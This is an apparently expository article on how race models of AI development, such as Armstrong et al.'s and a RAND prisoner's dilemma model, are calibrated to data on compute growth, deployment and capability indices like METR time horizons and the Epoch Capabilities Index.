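# Calibrating race models of AI development to historical compute and progress data

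## What a race model contains and what it means to calibrate one

A race model of AI development is a formal model or simulation in which rivals, usually companies or states, choose how fast to develop AI, and each one's choice affects the others' position or the risk they all face. The idea comes from economists, who from the late 1970s modelled patent races, in which several firms spend on research and the first to finish takes the reward. Models of AI races add the danger that a rival who finishes first by neglecting safety can cause a disaster for everyone, including itself.

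Calibrating a race model means setting its parameters, the fixed numbers in its equations, so that its output matches chosen values. These values may be measurements, but in work on AI races they are often judgements. Two models that contain no measurements are a good starting point because they show how much a modeller can do before calibrating anything.

### Two models without data

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability $c$ is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. Each team then chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team values its own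 success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams, so at $e = 1$ a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than watching an equally careful rival win. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$. Teams stop trimming when gain and loss balance, that is when $se/\mu = 1/n$, which gives

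$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

and a disaster probability of $1 - \mu/(en)$. If $\mu$ is as large as $en$ or larger, every team chooses total safety.

Some of the model's results require no measurement because they hold whatever the parameter values. Risk falls when capability counts for more relative to corner-cutting (a higher $\mu$), and it rises with enmity and with the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues also found that risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'.

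The results on information, however, are more sensitive to assumptions than the others. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* analysed a related model in which the better performer does not always win. In that model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small lead brings a much larger chance of victory. In less decisive races, openness helps because rivals may discover that the gap between them is too large for racing to be worthwhile. Even the direction of an effect can therefore depend on a parameter whose value theory does not determine.

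Armstrong and colleagues' model also can't give a credible probability of disaster. With $\mu$ and $e$ both set to 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. But $\mu$ measures the spread of capability in units of skimped safety, which no dataset records. The model has no time variable either, so teams choose only once and no quantity grows.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries in a similarly simple way in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff $A$ and the second gets $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even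 chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability $x$, which is less than one half. If one or both accelerate, each country bears a cost $c$, which represents catastrophic risk.

When both hold to the baseline, each expects $0.5A + 0.5B$. A country that breaks ranks expects $(1-x)A + xB - c$. Breaking ranks therefore pays when

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

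In that case each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If $c$ is larger than the left-hand side, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual racing stays stable too, because once one country accelerates, both bear $c$ anyway, and the other would only fall behind by holding back. With a prize gap $A - B$ of 100 and an $x$ of 0.3, both invented for illustration, the dividing line is $c = 20$.

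Abraham and colleagues assign no values to $A$, $B$, $c$ or $x$, so their model cannot be used to determine which side of the line the United States and China are on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) acknowledge the same limit in *Against racing to AGI*, where they ask readers to trust the ranking of outcomes in their payoff tables but put little weight on the numbers. They disagree with advocates of racing about the ranking.

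Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives, and here timing enters. Let $p$ be the chance that a round passes without AGI, $C$ the interim return to each country when both show restraint, and $F$ the interim return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country commits to one pace for the whole game, restraint is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\big[(0.5 - x)(A - B) - c\big] < C - F.$$

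With the invented numbers above and $c = 15$, the bracket equals 5. Restraint then requires an interim advantage of only about 0.6 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, but 5 if the chance is 50 percent. What the rivals should do therefore depends on how near AGI is, which the historical pace of AI might help estimate. Abraham and colleagues hold $p$ fixed and list a changing $p$ as one of the extensions still to be made.

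### The parts that need numbers

To produce dates or probabilities, a race model needs numbers for five things: how fast inputs such as chips and money grow, how fast those inputs turn into capability, how fast knowledge spills over from leader to follower, how much finishing first or second is worth, and how risky development is. Modellers often express the second as a research elasticity, the percentage rise in the pace of progress from a one percent rise in research compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. Many models express the risk as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet.

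Many race models are mostly uncalibrated. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a team that ignores safety advances $s$ times as fast as a careful one over $W$ development steps, but loses its market share if someone exposes it. The speed gain $s$ can be any number above 1, and the paper doesn't specify how many months a step takes.

Historical data covers the five parts very unevenly. There are records of the compute that companies have bought and of their models' test scores, and a shorter record of followers catching up. There is no record of payoffs or risk at the finish, because no one has won the prize and no race has ended in catastrophe. Laboratory experiments can supply a little of what is missing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and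 unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development. Because the experimenter set the stakes, this result doesn't show what a real lab stands to win or lose.

Compute is the best-recorded input, but the word covers several quantities. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train one model. Installed compute is the capacity that one actor, or the whole industry, has running at a given time for all uses. Training compute can rise while installed compute stays the same, for example when a lab moves chips from serving customers to its next training run.

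Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by an index of algorithmic efficiency, measured relative to a base year. If a lab trains a model with $10^{26}$ FLOP, using methods that need a quarter of the compute that base-year methods needed, the effective compute is $4 \times 10^{26}$ base-year FLOP.

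### Where the values come from

A modeller can estimate a parameter from data. For example, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND model of whether one bloc's lead in AGI fades or compounds, sets capital's share of income at 0.3 because decades of national accounts show a share of around 0.30 to 0.35.

A modeller can also fit a parameter to a scenario target, a number from judgement or a written scenario rather than from data. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing through the period in which AI comes to surpass human scientists. Gan takes two such targets from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan then solves for the parameter values that reproduce both numbers.

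The other two routes are simpler. Gan assumes a research elasticity of 0.5. Sytsma draws values for the uncertain parameters at random from a range, for thousands of simulated runs, and looks for results that persist across the runs. For instance, the parameter for how strongly wider use of AI improves the technology ranges from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a dominant effect).

A parameter fitted to a scenario target is easy to mistake for an estimate. Gan reports the safety yield, the rate at which safety research adds knowledge, as 0.086116 a month. That precision shows only how closely the calculation hit its target, a 40 percent probability of catastrophe under regulation, which is a judgement. Gan also changes the target for full-speed development from 75 percent to 25 percent, and the model can match that too.

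Gan's table of parameters shows this distinction by marking entries as scenario targets, assumed, imposed, fitted or implied. Gan adds that the numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate any lab's capabilities or the risk of catastrophe. A fitted value can depend on an imposed one. For example, Gan imposes a research share of 50 percent, then fits contest sensitivity (how strongly a head start in time raises a lab's odds of winning the prize) so that racing labs choose exactly that share. Even the growth of installed compute, which doubles every six months in the model, is labeled "assumed", although records are better for compute growth than for any other part of a race.

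Sytsma sorts parameters by the quality of the evidence for them. The top tier holds standard economic quantities such as capital's share and the depreciation rate. The middle tier holds values extrapolated from earlier technologies. The rate at which a gap in deployment closes, for example, is based on smartphones, whose adoption rose from 10 to 50 percent in four years. The bottom tier is specific to AGI, and Sytsma calls it speculative. It includes the productivity of an AI worker, which ranges from 1 to 16 times that of a human. The upper end assumes that an AI works every hour of the week, about 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, and multiplies this by a guess that it might also be four times as efficient.

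The parameters with the best evidence are not necessarily the ones that most affect the result. Cutting capital's share from 0.3 to 0.1, for example, changes the proportion of Sytsma's runs that end in lasting dominance by less than one percentage point. The feedbacks between technology and deployment, which are in the bottom tier for evidence, can determine whether a lead grows or fades.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a wider set of actors, with six AI developers competing for customers and funding while an evaluator scores them and a regulator watches. It anchors the four starting benchmarks to real tests. The weights for what customers need are "hand-calibrated", and the paper lists them and the linear scoring rule among its deliberate modelling choices. It presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a predictor.

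Calling a model "calibrated" therefore tells a reader rather little until the author says what it was calibrated against. Gan solves for values that reproduce a scenario. Sytsma calibrates mostly by choosing the two ends of a range, and Dave and colleagues set their customer weights by hand.

### When more than one answer fits

Even with real data, many values of a parameter may fit equally well. A parameter is identified if the available data can single out one value.

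Armstrong and colleagues' formula, $s = \mu/(en)$, illustrates the problem. It gives the level of care $s$ taken by $n$ rival teams when nobody knows anyone's capability. Suppose an observer could measure $s$ in a race between two teams and found $s = 0.5$. The formula then requires $\mu/e = 1$, which is one equation in two unknowns. Bitter rivals in a race where capability counts for a good deal ($e = 1$, $\mu = 1$) match the measurement exactly, and so do milder rivals in a race where corner-cutting counts for more ($e = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.5$). Measuring $s$ more precisely would not help, because the data identify only the ratio of $\mu$ to $e$.

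The original measurement fits both the bitter rivals and the mild ones perfectly, but a policy can affect the two pairs differently. When each team knows only its own capability, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a disaster probability of 67 percent for the bitter rivals and 78 percent for the mild ones. If the teams publish their capabilities, the probability is 67 percent for both pairs. Publication therefore lowers the risk by eleven percentage points for the mild rivals and doesn't change it for the bitter ones.

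The RAND prisoner's dilemma has the same weakness. An observer who sees both countries accelerating cannot conclude that the prize outweighs the risk, since mutual racing is also stable when the risk is larger. Capability records are similarly ambiguous, because a better model may reflect more compute or better algorithms. If capability depends on effective compute, a test score constrains only the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency.

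Sytsma sets an upper limit on how fast a technology lead could reinforce itself by multiplying the share of software progress that matters for overall quality (0.5), the share of the leader's speed-up that rivals fail to copy (0.25), and the size of the speed-up. Only the product of the two shares, 0.125, affects the limit. Sytsma supports the first share with studies that credit algorithms with 40 to 60 percent of improvement at the frontier, but cites no evidence for the second, even though doubling it would double the limit.

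A modeller can separate the two unknowns by finding a different kind of observation that depends on them in another combination. More often, the modeller assumes a value for one unknown. The fit then gives a single value for the other, which is only as reliable as the assumption.

### Thresholds

Much of the interest in race models is in whether and when someone will cross a threshold. The most concrete kind is a legal compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model under standardised protocols, as Dave and colleagues note. Projecting when labs will cross such a threshold requires little more than the growth rate of training compute. That growth rate doesn't determine what a model at the threshold can do, because algorithmic progress raises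 the capability achievable with a fixed amount of compute.

A capability milestone, such as AGI, is a description of what a system can do. Gan uses two milestones, a model that automates machine learning engineering and a model that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and places them at 0 and 1 on a capability index. To assign a date to a milestone, a modeller has to connect its description to a measurement, such as test scores. Gan's index reaches one half after about 15 of the 18 months, but no test corresponds to that value.

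A tipping point is a parameter value at which a model's behaviour changes in kind, such as $c = 20$ in the example of the two countries. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives two more, without data, for a pair of firms whose capabilities can outrun a steadily rising level of safety. When the hazard is below the first cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. Between the two cutoffs either can occur, and above the second, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

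In Sytsma's model, when hardware is plentiful, a lead grows on its own if $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$. Here $\beta$ is how strongly deployment improves technology, $\rho$ is how strongly technology drives deployment, and $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are the (negative) rates at which gaps in each close by themselves. If both gaps close at 0.2 a year, $\beta\rho$ must exceed 0.04. With $\beta$ and $\rho$ both at 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the lead fades, while with both at 0.3 it is 0.09 and the lead grows. Sytsma's range for both parameters is 0 to 1, which includes both outcomes. Early observation may not narrow that range much, because in Sytsma's illustrative runs, leads that later explode and leads that later vanish follow the same path while the initial head start lasts.

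## Measuring the growth of compute and deployment

Compute is better documented than any other input to a race model, but published estimates of its growth range from 2.5x to more than 5x a year. Much of that spread comes from authors measuring different things.

### From a list of models to a growth rate

A modeller first has to choose whether to measure the largest training run, the installed compute of the whole industry, or the compute available to one company. Training runs have the longest record, so they illustrate the procedure best.

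The next decision is which models count as frontier. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a large public database of AI models, counts a model if its training compute was among the ten largest to date when it came out. The modeller then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

$$\log_{10} C_i = a + b\,t_i + u_i$$

Here $C_i$ is the training compute of model $i$, $t_i$ is its release date in years, and $u_i$ is its distance from the line. Compute grows by a factor of $g = 10^b$ a year and doubles every $12 \log 2 / \log g$ months. For example, a slope of $b = 0.70$ means growth of 5x a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months. Epoch AI's line gives growth of 5.3x a year for frontier models released between 2010 and May 2024.

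A straight line assumes that growth kept the same pace throughout. To check this, a modeller fits alternatives, such as a line with a kink or a jump, and compares them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so a lower score is better. Epoch AI's straight line scored 222, while a line with a kink in January 2018 scored 201. After the kink, growth is 4.2x a year. The difference affects projections, since three years at 5.3x gives twice as much compute as three years at 4.2x.

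Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly until training runs passed about $10^{22}$ FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

Finally, Epoch AI estimated an interval by drawing models at random from its list, allowing repeats, and refitting the line 1,000 times. The middle 90 percent of the growth rates after the kink runs from 3.6x to 4.9x a year. This interval reflects chance in which models are on the list, but not the modeller's decisions. For instance, Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. With both included, the kinked line gives 3.3x a year since 2018, while a line that can also jump fits slightly better and gives about 4.4x.

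Growth estimates based on short records have much wider intervals. For the broader group of notable models, growth from February 2022 to May 2024 was 4.4x a year, but the 90 percent interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x.

### Which models are in the sample

Small changes to the rule for selecting frontier models matter little. In a separate analysis of what drives training compute, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between using the top 5, 10 or 15 models.

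Changing the type of model matters more. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, because they started far below the frontier and caught up with it around 2020. After that, compute for the ten largest grew about 5x a year. A modeller who projected 9.5x forward would be assuming that the catch-up growth continues, even though language models have already reached the frontier.

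Estimating growth from a hand-picked sample is riskier still. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on how much machine cognition a civilisation's energy supply could support, fits a line through twelve "representative" models, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to an estimated frontier run in 2026, which gives growth of 3.5x a year. Over three years that compounds to 43-fold growth, compared with 125-fold at 5x a year.

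Sharma calls the slope fragile and reports that dropping one low outlier, the language model BERT-Large, raises it towards 4.2x. Growth from $10^{17}$ to $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in fourteen years averages almost 4.8x a year, so the fitted slope depends heavily on which models Sharma chose between those endpoints. The 2026 endpoint is also doubtful, because it is an estimate and is smaller than the $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

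### Why supercomputers grow more slowly than training runs

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, applied the same kind of regression to 57 AI supercomputers that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they first became operational, between 2019 and March 2025. Performance grew 2.5x a year, doubling every 9.1 months. Epoch AI currently puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at about 5x a year since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. At these rates, after three years the supercomputers would be 16 times as fast and the training runs would use 125 times as much compute, an eightfold difference.

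The two figures are compatible because a supercomputer's performance is a speed, while training compute is an amount:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{duration}$$

Figures from Pilz and colleagues account for most of the gap. Their 2.5x includes government and university machines, while the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7x a year. Developers have moved to number formats with fewer bits, which let a chip do more operations per second. If each company system is rated in its fastest format, growth rises to 3.0x. The largest training runs also became 1.4x longer each year. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives 4.2, the same as the growth rate Epoch AI reports for frontier models since 2018.

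This breakdown is useful for projection because its parts have different limits. If training runs lengthened by 1.4x a year, a three-month run would grow to 16 months after five years, and newer chips would make a run that long a poor use of money. A modeller who extends the historical growth of training compute therefore has to assume that either runs keep getting longer or hardware growth speeds up to compensate. There is some slack in the meantime, since Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company systems had about ten times the speed that the largest known training runs needed.

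### The industry's compute and one company's share

Epoch AI fitted a line to quarterly sales of AI chips across the industry, converted into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, and found that sales have grown 3.3x a year since 2022. Chip sales are often a better input for a race model than the size of training runs, because they include the chips that labs use for experiments and for serving customers.

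But sales overstate installed compute because chips take time to install. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The regression is also simple and does not test for breaks in the trend, although Nvidia's AI sales jumped in 2023 and then settled at growth of about 70 percent a year in dollars. Newly installed compute grew 2.7x in 2025, at the bottom of the interval around 3.3x.

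A model with rival labs needs figures for each lab, but OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts of data centre power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power roughly tripled each year, but computing capacity grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the growth in computing capacity at about 17x over the two years, or roughly 4x a year. Three data points are too few to test reliably whether that pace is changing.

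| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 5x | 4x to 6x | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | 2.5x | 2.4x to 2.7x | 9.1 months | 2019 to March 2025 |
| AI chips sold worldwide (Epoch AI) | 3.3x | 2.7x to 4.1x | 7 months | since 2022 |
| Compute used by OpenAI (Epoch AI) | about 4x | none for the growth rate | about 6 months | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |

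Gan's race model assumes, as the previous section noted, that installed compute doubles every six months, or grows 4x a year. That is close to OpenAI's recent growth and near the top of the interval for the industry. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which supplies the compute figures for a well-known race scenario, uses bottlenecks in the chip supply chain instead of a regression to project that the world's stock of compute will grow 2.25x a year until December 2027. Over three years, compute would grow 64-fold at Gan's rate and 11-fold at the AI 2027 rate.

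A modeller can't set the growth rates of the labs and the industry independently. Suppose two labs together hold 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's stock triples. Epoch AI calculates that their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five. Soon after, the labs could grow no faster than the industry.

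### What the records leave out

Much less data is available on training runs after 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models how far AI could accelerate its own development, describes training compute data since then as scarce. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for any individual closed frontier model released in 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known.

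If the labs with the largest training runs have stopped publishing, a regression on the remaining models will understate growth in compute. The bootstrap can't detect this bias, because it only resamples models in the dataset.

Hardware records are also incomplete. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's. These gaps are a particular problem for models of a race between countries, because a trend fitted to a country's share could reflect changes in the dataset's coverage. China's share of the performance in the dataset rose from about 20 percent at the start of 2019 to about 40 percent in early 2022, then fell to about 15 percent by March 2025, when the United States had about 75 percent. Pilz and colleagues don't know whether the rise was real or an artefact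 of low coverage.

The ranking of the labs by compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.3 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind's at 1.0 to 2.5 million. Google owned about 5 million, but much of that serves cloud customers and other parts of the company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. A race model that set each company's starting compute to the chips it owned would put Google far ahead and give OpenAI almost none.

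The most important gap in the data may be how labs divide their compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and to training that never reached a product. The growth rate with the longest record, that of final training runs, therefore covers only a small part of the compute that drives research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the inference compute that labs use to run AI models as research assistants.

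A shift in how compute is split between research and customers can distort a calibration even when the total is accurate. OpenAI's compute was split about equally between the two in 2025, and research had a larger share in 2024. If that share had been 60 percent in 2024 (an invented figure) and fell to 50 percent while total compute quadrupled, research compute would have grown 3.3x. A model that makes progress depend on research compute, but uses the 4x growth in total compute, would overstate the growth of its input every year that the shift continued.

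### Revenue, users and adoption

Deployment is how widely people and firms use AI. Three kinds of series track it, and they measure rather different things.

Revenue is the most closely watched measure. AI companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI notes that tripling every quarter would mean growth of about 80x a year, which would take Anthropic from $30 billion to about $2.4 trillion. That rate is unsuitable for a model. Anthropic grew 10x in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues report that about 3x a year is typical for AI companies. Because revenue changes so quickly, a growth rate fitted to a few run rates depends heavily on which months the company chose to announce.

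User counts don't measure how much each person uses AI. OpenAI serves around one billion people, but someone who asks one question a week counts the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. The number of users could level off while compute per user rises sharply.

Adoption surveys, which ask firms whether they use AI, can cover a whole economy, but their results are sensitive to wording. When the US Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10 percent to about 18 percent. A modeller who fitted a growth rate to the combined series would mistake the effect of the new wording for growth in adoption.

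The remedy is to give each version of the question its own level and let both share one growth rate:

$$\log y_t = a + b\,t + d\,D_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the share of firms that answer yes, and $D_t$ is 0 before the survey question changed and 1 after. The term $d$ absorbs the jump between the two series, so $b$ reflects only growth within each one. Unless the survey asked both questions for a while, $d$ also absorbs any real growth that happened at the moment of the change.

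Adoption is also a poor measure of economic effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

### Exponential or S-shaped growth

The share of firms that use AI can't exceed 100 percent, so exponential growth has to end. The usual alternative is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

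$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

$K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the early growth rate and $t_0$ is the date at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. The proportional growth rate at any moment is $r(1 - y/K)$. When $y$ is far below $K$, this is almost exactly $r$, and the curve looks exponential. Early data can therefore be used to estimate $r$ fairly well, but they provide almost no information about $K$.

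If adoption is at the Census figure of 18 percent and is now growing at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year (an invented number), an exponential curve reaches 81 percent after five years. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent reaches 58 percent, and one with a ceiling of 40 percent reaches 37 percent. All three curves match the current level and growth rate. A longer record helps tell them apart only once growth has begun to slow, so modellers often borrow a ceiling or a speed from an earlier technology, as Sytsma does with smartphones.

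*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a qualitative model of national competition in which each country's AI resources follow an S-shape, growing quickly and then levelling off as the country runs short of skilled workers, electricity, water and infrastructure. Clancy and Naugle assume this pattern rather than fit it to data. It is plausible, since every physical input has some limit, but modellers can't use it to predict when growth will slow.

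The historical record of training compute does little to locate a ceiling. Epoch AI tested for kinks, jumps and hyperbolic growth (growth whose rate keeps rising), but did not test a logistic curve. Hyperbolic growth fitted the frontier models worse than an exponential did. Growth slowed at a kink in 2018, but then held steady at about 4x a year, which looks more like a change of pace than an approach to a limit.

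### How deployment enters a race model

Deployment can affect a race by paying for compute. A better model attracts customers, their money buys chips, and the chips produce a better model. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of this loop with elasticities, where each $\varepsilon$ is the percentage rise in one quantity from a one percent rise in another. If $Y$ is a lab's budget, $C$ its capabilities, $T$ its training compute and $D$ its data, the loop accelerates progress by itself when

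$$\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T} + \varepsilon_{C,D}) > 1.$$

As an invented example, suppose one percent more capability raises the budget by 0.5 percent, one percent more compute raises capability by 0.8 percent, and one percent more data raises it by 0.2 percent. Multiplying 0.5 by the sum of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.5, which is below 1, so the loop adds to growth but can't sustain an acceleration on its own. The formula assumes that spending on compute and data rises in proportion to the budget.

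Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors fund most of what labs spend, which complicates estimating $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$ from revenue. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Spending on that scale depends on what investors expect AI to earn later. A model calibrated to revenue alone would leave out much of the money now spent on chips. Calibrating to total spending would include that money, but would assume that investors stay as willing to fund labs as they are today. Serving customers also took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so in the short run more deployment can leave less compute for research.

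Labs can also learn from deployment, because users supply data, reveal failures and show which tasks are worth improving. This effect enters Cunningham and colleagues' model through $D$ and Sytsma's through the feedback parameter $\beta$.

The available series do little to show how much labs learn from their users. Adoption, revenue and capability have risen together for years, and would have done so whether labs were learning a great deal from users or nothing. To estimate the effect, a modeller would need to compare labs with similar compute and methods but very different numbers of users, and would need records of what each lab did with the data. Cunningham and colleagues report that even estimates of what labs spend on data are minimal.

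## Separating algorithmic progress from compute growth

Models have improved partly because developers used more training compute and partly because they found better architectures, training methods and data. A modeller needs to separate the two causes to project any future in which one changes without the other. An export control on chips, for example, slows the growth of compute but leaves researchers free to keep improving their methods.

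Researchers measure algorithmic progress at a fixed level of capability, so they first need a scale of capability.

### How the capability scales work

The simplest scale would be the score on one benchmark, a standard set of test questions. But a benchmark separates models only for a short time, because older models score near zero and newer ones soon score near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one long scale. They assumed that

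$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. With $\alpha_b = 2$, a model one unit more capable than that scores 88 percent.

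The estimated capabilities, difficulties and slopes are those that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models that never took the same test still get comparable capability estimates, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

The scores don't determine the units. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho, Denain and colleagues set the units by convention, giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units.

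A unit therefore has meaning only by comparison. On the original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the frontier has risen by about 0.55 a year. On the ECI, Cunningham and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), so one point corresponds to about 17 percent more compute.

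The other common scale is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve for each model:

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve, and $h$ is the 50 percent horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

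The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. With $\beta = 1$, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. If all models have equally steep curves, the two horizons grow at the same rate, as they do in METR's data. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (Ududec, 2025), treats the equal growth rates as a puzzle, since reliability might well have been harder to improve.

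Ududec also found that some groups of models beat or miss the curve's predictions together, so its errors are not random. He fitted an alternative in which a long task is a chain of steps and the model has to get every step right. This removed the pattern among models but left a similar one among tasks, so the time a person needs evidently doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard for a model.

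The two scales agree fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with their capability score ($R^2 = 0.85$, where 1 is a perfect fit). On that line, a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to horizons growing 7.6x a year, or doubling about every four months.

Both scales are least certain at the top, which is where a projection starts. To locate a 50 percent horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, its fitted success curve crosses 50 percent beyond the data, and a small change in the assumed steepness moves the crossing a long way. The ECI has a related problem with the newest benchmarks, on which few models score well. Ho, Denain and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for those benchmarks are probably too high.

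### Whether one number is enough

Both scales reduce capability to a single number. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses factor analysis to test how much this leaves out. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that would explain why scores on different tests rise together. The data came from a leaderboard that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published in July 2026. It had complete results for 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work.

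When Zhu extracted three factors, the strongest accounted for 74.5 percent of the variance that the benchmarks share, and only that one met a standard statistical rule for keeping factors. With linear methods, a plain average of the other benchmarks predicted 77 percent of the variance in the four work benchmarks, while three factors predicted 81 percent. With decision trees, the plain average predicted better than the three factors.

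A single general score can be more misleading when a modeller compares two labs. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models do better than their general score predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. If coding ability matters most for speeding up AI research, the gap between labs on a general index may be the wrong input for a race model.

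Release date alone also explains about half of the variation in the strongest factor ($R^2 = 0.505$). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. For models with known training compute, removing the date and compute trends together lowered the share by less than removing the date trend alone. Zhu thinks the likely reason is that later models are also larger, so date and compute account for the same variation. This overlap is the main obstacle to separating the effects of compute and algorithms.

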